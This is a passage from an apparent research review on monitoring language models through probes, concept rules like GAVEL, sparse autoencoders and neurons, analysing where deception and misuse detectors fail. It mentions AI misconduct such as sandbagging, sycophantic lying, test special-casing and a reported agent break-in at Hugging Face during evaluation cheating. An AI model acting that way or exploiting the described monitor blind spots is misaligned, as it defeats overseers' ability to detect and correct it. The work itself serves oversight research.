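A category such as "hate speech" can be too broad for a good detector. In *GAVEL*, Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026) point out that a probe trained on hate-speech data may flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures, because that subject matter is common throughout the training examples. Their system uses AND and OR to combine 23 narrower concepts, called cognitive elements, into rules. The rule for racist content requires that the model is creating content, the topic is ethnic or racial identity, and the text contains a threat or hate speech. A history lesson would normally meet only some of these conditions.

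To teach the detector an element, the researchers show the monitored model short texts that express it and ask the model to revise each one while thinking about the element. They record the activations and use them to train a small recurrent network, which can account for token order, to estimate which elements are present. In the experiments, a rule usually fires once all its required elements have appeared anywhere in the conversation, so a long, innocent conversation could in principle trigger a rule because the elements appeared in separate parts of it.

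Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the system on Mistral-7B with nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, romance scams and encouragement of delusions. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of misuse it detected and the share of harmless conversations it did not flag, was 0.96. Its average false-alarm rate rounded to zero. A classifier that learned each kind of misuse as a single category had a balanced accuracy of 0.92 and raised false alarms on 7 per cent of harmless conversations overall and 35 per cent in the phishing test.

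GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL on plain cases when it was given only the text and told what to look for. When the researchers padded the harmful conversations with benign chat, GPT-4 caught only 12 per cent of the conversations that encouraged delusions, while GAVEL still caught more than 85 per cent in every category.

However, GPT-4.1 wrote both the examples of the elements and the test conversations, which probably made the test easier. On conversations from other sources, GAVEL wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of the harmless ones in one public dataset but 8.8 per cent in another, UltraChat. At UltraChat's rate, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get 88,000 false alarms daily.

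### The case for a fixed list

One strength of GAVEL's rules is that they are easy to dispute. For example, the rule against election propaganda fires whenever the model creates content and the topic is electoral politics. As written, that covers a leaflet telling voters when the polls open. Anyone can read the rule, see the problem and argue for a narrower version. But the monitor is only partly transparent, because a neural network still decides whether each element is present.

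A definition also gives people a standard for counting mistakes. If a company says what "reward hacking" means, independent reviewers can read a sample of runs and count how many the probe misses and how many it flags wrongly. The resulting rates need careful use, because the share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common the behaviour is. If a fraction π of runs is bad, and the monitor flags a share t of bad runs and a share f of good ones, the proportion of correct alarms is

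πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

If a monitor catches 95 per cent of bad runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones, about 99 per cent of its alarms are correct when half of all runs are bad. When one run in 10,000 is bad, a million runs produce 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. To plan a response, an overseer most needs to know what share of alarms will be correct, and a company that publishes only its probe's accuracy leaves that out.

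Fixed concepts also make it easier to compare models. The examples are ordinary text, so a developer can run the same ones through a new model and train a new probe. Rozenfeld and colleagues reused their examples and rules on four models, and Abdelwahab and colleagues reused theirs on seven. An overseer can then ask whether a new version has more undetected misconduct than the old one, using the same definition for both. However, shared examples don't guarantee that the probes measure equivalent processes in different models.

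Accountability may be the strongest reason to fix concepts in advance. A company can promise to check for particular behaviours, and a regulator can later establish whether it did. Such a promise is harder to make about categories that an unsupervised method has yet to produce. Abdelwahab and colleagues object to sparse autoencoders partly because nobody controls which concepts the method detects, which they call "very problematic, especially in matters of trust".

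Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that training a model on a monitor's outputs can make the monitor less reliable, so any promise about what a monitor will catch has to include retesting it.

### Learning the template instead of the lie

A probe can pass its tests by detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A probe trained on one subject had an AUC of 1 on the other two, meaning it gave every false answer a higher score than every honest one.

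The probe may not be the general lie detector it appears to be. The lies followed the same template in every subject, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template. Lies about chemistry are not a very new kind of input for a probe trained on lies about capital cities if both are elicited in the same way. A stricter test would use a different form of deception.

Other researchers have tried to remove such clues with instruction-pair probes. The model receives the same response under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. The response might begin "The blue whale is the". The probe reads the activations during the response but skips the last five tokens, so its input doesn't include whether the sentence ends truthfully. Since the words of the response are identical, the probe can only distinguish the two cases by what the instruction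 changed inside the model.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 version of this method by Goldowsky-Dill's team scored above 0.96 on tests involving insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. In later tests, such probes often flagged fiction and role-play, possibly because they partly detect the difference between recalling facts and making things up. Both instructions also ask the model to pretend, so none of the examples show a model speaking simply as itself.

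Natarajan and colleagues then trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which design choices mattered. The wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, the layer for 2.7 per cent and the set of facts for 2.5 per cent. The team takes this as evidence that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. It also means that two laboratories' "deception probes" could be quite different monitors because their prompts differ by one sentence.

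### Several kinds of lie

Better examples will not solve the problem if "deception" covers several processes inside the model. Natarajan and colleagues tested this possibility by writing instruction pairs for particular types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. They compared the resulting probes with the generic one on ten datasets, several of them from MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie about things they appear to know.

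| Test | Generic probe (AUC) | Best probe for a specific type (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion game with explicit instructions to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The generic probe was excellent at detecting deception when someone had told the model to lie, but nearly useless for detecting sandbagging. On MASK's known facts, it did worse than guessing, giving honest answers higher deception scores than lies more often than not. A company that tested it only on the persuasion game would not have discovered these failures.

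The right-hand column somewhat overstates how well the probes work, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. With 23 candidates, some would look good by luck. Probes the team matched to a known type in advance often beat the generic one on synthetic data, which supports the idea but is an easier test than real use. When the team instead used separate data to pick one probe for all purposes, the average rose only to 0.721.

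*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four, but were barely better than chance on two kinds of lie, with an AUC of about 0.55.

One was sycophantic lying, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The researchers count this as a lie because the model gave a different answer when it wasn't under pressure. That assumption is reasonable but not certain, since a model might actually be persuaded by someone who claims a doctorate in mathematics. In that case, a probe that detected no lie would be right but would be marked wrong under the dataset's labels.

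The other kind depended on what the user expected. When a user asks the model to play a dishonest person, the user expects false statements, so the team counted true ones as lies. A probe trained on these examples scored about 0.28 on the ordinary ones, as one would expect if it had learned to treat true statements as suspect. Researchers have to decide whether playing a liar counts as lying before asking whether a model has one representation of deception.

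A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and domain-specific directions. But a direction that works on every domain need not correspond to a single process. Suppose that lies about facts shift the activations by a vector d₁, and sycophantic lies shift them by a vector d₂ at right angles to d₁. Both kinds of lie raise the score of a probe with the single direction w = d₁ + d₂, because w·d₁ = |d₁|² and w·d₂ = |d₂|², even though they shift the activations in separate directions.

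Steering results give some support to this reading. Changing activations along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while changing them along the general direction made its performance slightly worse, so the model may not use the general direction to decide what to say. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), which treated fabrication and omission separately, also found that what detects deception can differ from what controls it.

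Ying and colleagues could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = 0.98) by comparing its direction with that of a probe trained on the new domain. Their measure is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ records how the activations vary together in the new data. This is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on that data, so it makes sense that it predicts transfer. It cannot warn anyone about a new kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe already trained on that kind.

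### Birds, bats and liars

Outright lies, omissions and sycophantic answers can all leave someone with a false belief while coming from different processes in the model. The category "deception" may therefore resemble "flying tetrapods" (four-limbed animals that fly), which includes birds and bats although they evolved flight separately. A biologist would be wrong to expect bats to have feathers just because birds use feathers to fly.

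A category that combines different things can still be useful. An airport trying to prevent collisions can reasonably count birds and bats together, because both pose the same danger to aircraft even though they evolved flight separately. Similarly, an overseer can reasonably use a single "deception" alarm if the correct response to every kind of deception is to stop the run and call a person. The alarm then doesn't need to separate the kinds of deception according to how the model represents them internally.

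A probe trained to detect instructed lies cannot be assumed to detect sandbagging too. When the behaviours in a category share an effect but not a process, each known behaviour needs its own test, and often its own detector. A designer could join the detectors with OR, as GAVEL does with its elements, but this raises the false-positive rate. Ten independent detectors that each wrongly flag 1 per cent of good runs would together flag about 9.6 per cent of them (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

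The category is also a poor guide to fixing a model. Making a model more honest by changing its activations requires knowing which process to change, and the steering results suggest that the most general direction may be the wrong one to change.

The comparison with biology is weaker in two respects. Unlike separate origins of flight, processes in a network can overlap to any degree, and nothing determines how much overlap makes them one process. Networks also change much faster. In Ying and colleagues' tests, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the original Llama 70B model, but only 0.62 in the version trained to be a chat assistant. The group worked less well as a single category after that training, so an overseer who has checked that "deception" works as one category has to check again whenever the model is trained further.

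### Harms that nobody listed

Even perfect detectors find only the concepts they were built to detect. GAVEL's 23 elements include threats, taxation, payment tools and the writing of database queries, but none covers test files or expected outputs. The coding agent that special-cases its tests would therefore register at most as "creating content".

Rozenfeld and colleagues ran into a smaller version of this limit when they tested GAVEL on a model that promotes itself while giving medical advice. Their rule looked for trust-building together with healthcare, a topic missing from the original list. With this rule, GAVEL caught 73 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-4. They also built a tool that writes new elements and rules from a plain description of a harm. The tool makes a list easy to extend, but someone still has to think of the harm and describe it first.

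Predefined concepts can cover acts that nobody foresaw if they are broad enough. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to work out how to cheat on an evaluation. Few people would have put that exact behaviour on a list, but it falls under both "cheating" and "unauthorised access". However, only a test on transcripts of such break-ins could show whether a probe trained on simple examples of cheating in code would respond to them.

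Overseers can estimate how much misconduct their list of concepts misses by reading a random sample of the runs in which every score was low. If they read 3,000 such runs and find no misconduct, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than one unflagged run in a thousand. In a system with a million unflagged runs a day, there could still be almost a thousand bad ones daily. The estimate also holds only if the readers would recognise a new kind of misconduct.

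## Do unsupervised methods find the model's own categories?

Sparse autoencoders could help reveal misconduct that nobody listed in advance, but only if their latents match distinctions the model uses. Some latents are artifacts of the method.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers choose one place in a model, run a large body of text through it and record the activations there for every token. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild those activations from a short list of active latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard equations. The encoder turns the activations x into a list of latent values f:

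f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc has one row of weights per latent, b_enc sets a threshold for each, and σ replaces negative results with zero. Each row works much like a probe, except that nobody supplied labelled examples for it. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Every latent has its own direction in W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by the latent's value, adds the results together and adds a constant, b_dec. Training adjusts all of these weights to reduce the loss

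‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

where m is the number of latents. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the L1 penalty, which pushes most latent values to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but makes the reconstruction less accurate.

Without a sparsity penalty, many sets of directions would fit the activations equally well. If a matrix of directions D rebuilds the activations as Df, then for any invertible matrix R, the directions DR with latent values R⁻¹f rebuild them equally well. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues note in *Causal Differentiating Concepts* that unsupervised learning without further assumptions has infinitely many correct solutions. Sparsity is the assumption meant to select one.

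The L1 penalty also requires fixing the length of every decoder direction at one. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve all its latent values and double its decoder directions, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. A newer design, TopK, replaces the penalty by keeping the k largest latent values for each token and setting the rest to zero.

This design assumes that a concept is a direction, that a stronger presence of the concept moves the activations further along it, and that only a few concepts are active on any token. Some of what a model represents has a different shape. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which the days of the week formed a ring in GPT-2's activations, and an autoencoder needs several separate latents to cover a ring.

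The researcher must choose the number of latents in advance, and usually picks far more than there are activations because of a hypothesis called superposition. It holds that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of this work, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain that reading one direction therefore also picks up part of any overlapping concept that is active at the same time. This causes little trouble if few concepts are active at once, so the hypothesis depends on sparsity too.

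### The animal latent that misses dogs

The sparsity penalty can distort the categories even when all of these assumptions hold. Suppose a model represents "animal" with the direction **a** and whatever is specific to dogs with the direction **d**, where **a** and **d** are perpendicular and have length one. A passage about a cat produces the activations **a** (ignoring whatever is specific to cats), and a passage about a dog produces **a** + **d**.

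An autoencoder with two latents can rebuild both inputs perfectly by giving each direction its own latent. A dog then activates both latents at a value of 1, so the L1 penalty is 2. The second latent can instead point along **a** + **d**, which becomes (**a** + **d**)/√2 when scaled to the required length of one. That latent rebuilds the dog at a value of √2 while the animal latent stays at 0, so the penalty is only about 1.41.

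| Input | Separate latents (animal, dog-specific) | Penalty | Merged latent (animal, whole dog) | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Dog | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both versions give perfect reconstruction with two latents, so training favours the merged one, which the encoder can easily produce. If the animal latent's row of weights is **a** − **d**, its value is **a**·(**a** − **d**) = 1 for a cat and (**a** + **d**)·(**a** − **d**) = 0 for a dog. A monitor that watched the "animal" latent would therefore detect cats and miss every dog.

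Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption. They first demonstrated it on artificial data built from four known directions. An autoencoder with four latents recovered all four directions when they occurred independently, but when one direction occurred only alongside a second, the latent for the second, more general direction stopped responding to inputs that contained both. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation.

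They then looked for it in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using the first letters of words. One latent appeared to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short". A latent that responded to variants of "short" was active instead. Its direction was only slightly aligned with "starts with S", but it was active at about five times the usual strength, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S" information.

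Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model was using this information by ablating (switching off) the "short" latent. This strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The information about the first letter had therefore moved into a latent that appears from its label to be about one word.

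Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in autoencoders with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the main latent was completely inactive and one other latent had by far the largest effect.

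The structure in the spelling example is also easy to find in misconduct, since every case of special-casing a test is also a case of cheating. An autoencoder could therefore learn a "cheating" latent that doesn't activate on special-casing, especially if special-casing is common enough to have its own latent. Someone who checked only the passages that activated the "cheating" latent most strongly would see nothing wrong, because all of them would be about cheating.

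Chanin and colleagues could detect the gap because their probe, trained on labelled words, classified "short" as starting with S. No autoencoder they tested matched their probes at identifying first letters. To check a discovered category for such gaps, overseers need an independent way to tell which inputs belong to it, which in practice means a predefined concept.

Feature splitting is a milder problem than absorption. In one Gemma autoencoder, "starts with L" was split into two latents, one for capital letters and one for lower case. An overseer who knows about both can count the concept as present when either is active. Absorption is harder to repair because the missing cases may be scattered over many latents whose labels do not mention the general concept.

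### Changing only the random seed

An autoencoder starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. If the latents were simply the model's own categories, changing the seed should make little difference to them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders with different seeds on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Each had 32,768 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

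They paired the latents of the two autoencoders to maximise their total similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder directions and the decoder directions (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. For a larger autoencoder with about 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

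Some unmatched latents were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the latent paired with it in the other autoencoder had almost nothing in common with it. One training run can therefore find an understandable category that another misses.

Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used this penalty and fewer latents had found that more than 90 per cent of latents were shared. But this agreement does not rule out absorption. In the dog example, the merged latent gives a lower loss whatever the seed, so every run could produce an "animal" latent with the same gap.

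Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report less discouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and the average rate was about 75 per cent. Stable latents, those that reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, contributed most to reconstructing the activations and predicting the next token. Removing them did much more damage to both than removing four times as many unstable latents, a ratio chosen to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active.

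The unstable latents also tended to be less interesting. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, against 11 per cent for stable latents, which more often described phrases and broader groups of meaning. Individual unstable latents did not reappear, but the region of activation space they covered together did. One interpretation is that the seed often affects only how the autoencoder divides up a region, while the region itself is a property of the model.

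This is good evidence that seed dependence is not pure noise, but less reassuring for monitoring. Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance by the average effect on ordinary text, where misconduct is rare. A latent for an unusual kind of sabotage could barely affect that average and still be the one an overseer most needs. Unstable latents were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens and stable ones on 0.44 per cent, so latents for rare behaviour may be more likely to be unstable.

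Several methods now make autoencoders more consistent between training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new autoencoder. The new autoencoder was much more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed the activations almost as well. They also cite a 2025 study in which training on text written by the model itself, instead of outside text, improved agreement between seeds.

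Agreement between autoencoders can mislead, however, because it may come from a shared random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in its Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another group had matched latents across layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed. A developer could make its vocabulary perfectly reproducible by never changing the seed, but that would not show that the vocabulary reflects the model's own categories.

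### Changing the number of latents

Leask and colleagues asked whether a large enough autoencoder would find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made up of units that can't be divided further. To test for completeness, they trained eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small and moved latents from larger ones into smaller ones.

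Some latents transferred from the larger autoencoder reduced the smaller one's error, so they carried information it had lacked. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Other transferred latents increased the error because they duplicated existing information, and these worked only as replacements for existing latents. A larger autoencoder therefore adds new categories and changes existing ones.

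Enlarging an autoencoder can also combine the model's categories instead of dividing them more finely. If a model represents three colours and three shapes separately, an autoencoder with six latents can give one to each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. With nine latents, it can give one to each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The larger autoencoder is sparser, but its latents no longer show that blue squares and blue circles share a colour. The same pressure for sparsity merged "animal" with "dog", but here the merging requires extra latents.

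To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation in the original directions.

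Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task. This is practical when the task is defined, but an overseer looking for unforeseen misconduct has no task to tune for. The overseer would have to watch several vocabularies at once or accept that the chosen size may miss something.

### Plausible categories from random networks

Autoencoders can produce readable latents even when the model has learned nothing. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Heap and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights and found that automatic labelling still produced plausible descriptions of the latents. The text itself has structure, such as recurring words and punctuation, and even a random network passes some of that structure on.

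Shi and colleagues separately report that, on trained networks, autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. The two results show that a convincing label is weak evidence, so developers should report how a random control does on the same test. Neither result shows that trained autoencoders on trained models find nothing.

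### Are neurons the natural units?

Researchers turned to autoencoders because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs. In a study of a small one-layer model, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". If that conclusion is wrong, researchers could use neurons instead of training an autoencoder. Neurons are fixed once the model is trained, so researchers would have no seed or size to choose.

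There is also a mathematical reason to look at neurons rather than arbitrary directions. The network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value separately, so rotating the values before applying the function would give a different result. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that many earlier comparisons with autoencoders missed this advantage because they used the output of the block that contains the neurons, after the network had already mixed the neurons' values together.

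Arora and colleagues compared the options on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The parents", the model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". They looked for a circuit, a small set of units that produces this behaviour, and tested it by replacing every unit outside the circuit with its average value. If the correct verb still gets the higher probability, the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. They also did the reverse, replacing the units inside the circuit, which should remove the correct verb's advantage.

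Using the neurons' own values instead of the block's output made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, a circuit of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests and was as compact as the autoencoder circuits. The team also found small groups of neurons that linked a city to its state, and steering them could change the model's answer about the state capital. These tasks are simple and well defined, so it is unclear whether a few hundred neurons could account for something like concealment.

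Cammarata makes a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range) have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last uses look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know about the middle step. Some other apparent mixtures came from the interpreters' tools. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs until the researchers noticed that it often predicted that the next word would be "boat".

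Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and which activations are weak enough to ignore. Counting a neuron's offshoots as part of its main job makes more neurons appear to have only one. That may be the right way to describe how a neuron developed, but an alarm built on the "iy" neuron would still need to distinguish its uses.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap examine both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks like a mixture of concepts, but in both cases it promotes the name "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent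 of the time or less.

This supports Cammarata's view only in part. A neuron that promoted "John" in one passage and something unrelated in another would pass the test, because it would never do both at once. Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A reader who understood each neuron would still have to work out how they combine to represent the fact.

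The number of neurons to assemble may be very large. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the specialised "expert" blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token.

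This reply shows that neurons with a single clear function would not be enough to make a report readable, because a monitor built on them would still need some way to choose which ones to show. It does not refute the 90 per cent estimate, since each of those 286,000 neurons could still have a single clear function. inneratom-ai has announced a separate test of that claim.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition, a type of compression, in the residual stream (the running total that carries information between layers), where there is more need for it. Linsefors doesn't expect it in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is right, researchers could read neurons directly but would need something like an autoencoder for the residual stream.

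### Whether there is a definite list to find

Whichever units researchers read, the model may have no definite list of concepts. "Cheating" could be a single concept or several, including special-casing, editing tests and copying answers. A model might use the broad concept in one computation and the narrow ones in another. There may then be no single answer to which version the model really has, and the autoencoder's size, rather than the network, would determine which version researchers find.

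Some useful units may also have no counterpart in the text. For example, a unit could track how many times the model has repeated a step. Someone who read only the passages that activated this unit might see no pattern, because its meaning depends on how later computation uses it.

A model could follow a rule without having any unit that represents it. Fluent English speakers say "big red bus" and not "red big bus", though few have ever thought about the rule. Similarly, a model's tendency to hide mistakes might come from many small habits working together, with nothing in it that represents hiding. In that case, a catalogue of the model's units would have no entry for the tendency, however good the labels were.

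Evidence that many concepts have clear directions does not resolve this doubt, because researchers use tools designed to find such directions, and concepts that fit the tools poorly are less likely to appear in the results. Still, overseers do not need a complete vocabulary. One that reveals half of the unforeseen kinds of misconduct would be very useful, as long as nobody treats a lack of detections as proof that a model is safe.

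### How far the parallel with numerical taxonomy goes

In both numerical taxonomy and interpretability, the data constrain the groups a method finds but don't fully determine them. Numerical taxonomists could change a tree by choosing whether to count traits that two organisms both lack as similarities. Interpretability researchers can likewise change a dictionary by adjusting the sparsity penalty or the number of latents, or by choosing between L1 and TopK.

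Autoencoders are less repeatable than clustering programs, which normally give the same tree every time for the same table and rules. Two autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds can differ in most of their latents. Sokal and Sneath expected similarities to stabilize as taxonomists added characters. Similarly, Paulo and Belrose found that training autoencoders for longer increased agreement between seeds, although adding more latents reduced it.

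Reconstruction error measures how well the latents represent the activations, but not whether they explain anything, a weakness it shares with the cophenetic correlation that taxonomists used to check their trees. Paulo and Belrose therefore describe the task as finding "useful ways of cutting up the activation space into categories", which is close to Gilmour's view that a classification should be judged by its purpose.

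The most important difference is still that researchers can intervene on a network, whereas taxonomists could not remove a trait from a bee's ancestors and observe the effect on its descendants.

### Testing whether a category does any work

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a unit, and steering tests whether changing the unit is enough to alter the behaviour. Chanin and colleagues used ablation to show that the model got the first letter of "short" from an unexpected latent, which reading labels would not have shown. Such tests apply to any kind of unit, including a probe's direction, so researchers can also use them to compare discovered and predefined concepts on equal terms. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, for example, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that steering with neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods.

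Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of evidence about a concept and reserve the top for experiments that change the concept and measure the effect on behaviour.

Successfully steering a model with a vector doesn't prove that the vector represents a concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained one steering vector that produced four different behaviours at four different strengths, and also found two vectors that each steered the model towards one task but, when added together, steered it towards an unrelated one. If a direction simply represented a concept, increasing its strength should produce more of that concept, and adding two directions should combine their concepts.

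Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so ordinary latents may be less misleading. Still, the vectors show that one successful steering experiment is not enough to establish what a direction means. The evidence is stronger if the effect grows steadily with steering strength, ablation produces the opposite effect, and unrelated behaviour stays the same.

Ablation also can't show which latents cause misconduct that has not yet come to light, because researchers need examples of a behaviour to see whether it disappears. They could instead steer with each latent in turn and watch for harmful results, but testing each of 16,384 latents at five strengths on 100 prompts would take more than 8 million runs. Steering can also push activations into states that the model would never reach on its own.

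Goyal and colleagues build the causal test into discovery by searching for concepts that must change for the model's behaviour to change. In their example, a model predicts from a short biography whether someone earns a six-figure salary. It predicts yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants the prediction depends on whether the person seems to be a man or a woman. Occupation and gender are therefore the concepts to find, and the method does not need labels for either.

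The method assumes that changing one concept is enough to move between certain groups of answers. Under this assumption, Goyal and colleagues prove that it recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and scale. On artificial data with two known factors and a linear mixture, the recovered concepts had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for a method that only reconstructed its input. A large language model has far more than two factors, and in real cases nobody can verify the assumption.

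The method does not require naming the concepts in advance, but it still needs the behaviour sorted into groups, either by an expert or by clustering the model's output probabilities. For the coding agent, someone would probably have to separate the runs in which the agent cheated from those in which it did not. The method might then reveal causes of cheating that nobody had thought of, such as the agent's estimate of whether the task is possible, but "cheating" would still be a predefined concept.

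## Which approach does better on the same monitoring tasks?

Researchers compare monitoring methods with two kinds of test. In a detection test, they choose a concept and measure how reliably each method detects it. In an auditing test, they plant a problem in a model and see which methods help an investigator find it without knowing what to look for.

Most published comparisons are detection tests, which favour predefined concepts. Researchers training a probe know which concept will be tested and can collect examples of it, while those training an autoencoder can't be sure that one of its latents will match the concept.

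### Five hundred named concepts

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) ran a large detection test on two small Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The 500 concepts came from the labels of a published collection of autoencoders for these models, so each concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that expressed it, and the monitored model wrote 72 ordinary responses. The supervised methods trained on these 144 examples.

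The test set included some deliberately hard examples that used a related word in a different sense, so a test for the concept of river banks might mention a savings bank. The team measured detection by AUC, the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. They also used most of the methods to steer the model towards each concept. A language model rated the results from 0 to 2 for fluency, relevance to the request and presence of the concept, and the team combined the three ratings into one.

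| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The latent with the matching label did far worse than the probe. But when Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the training examples to choose the best latent, they closed about nine-tenths of the gap. Most of the failure therefore came from the labels. The autoencoder usually had a latent that could separate the examples, but the matching published label belonged to a different one.

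Even the higher score calls for caution, because a classifier that only counted words did almost as well without looking inside the model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards particular words and miss more abstract ideas. An overseer is more interested in behaviour such as concealment, which an agent can carry out in ordinary words, so success on these 500 concepts is weak evidence that any of the methods would detect it.

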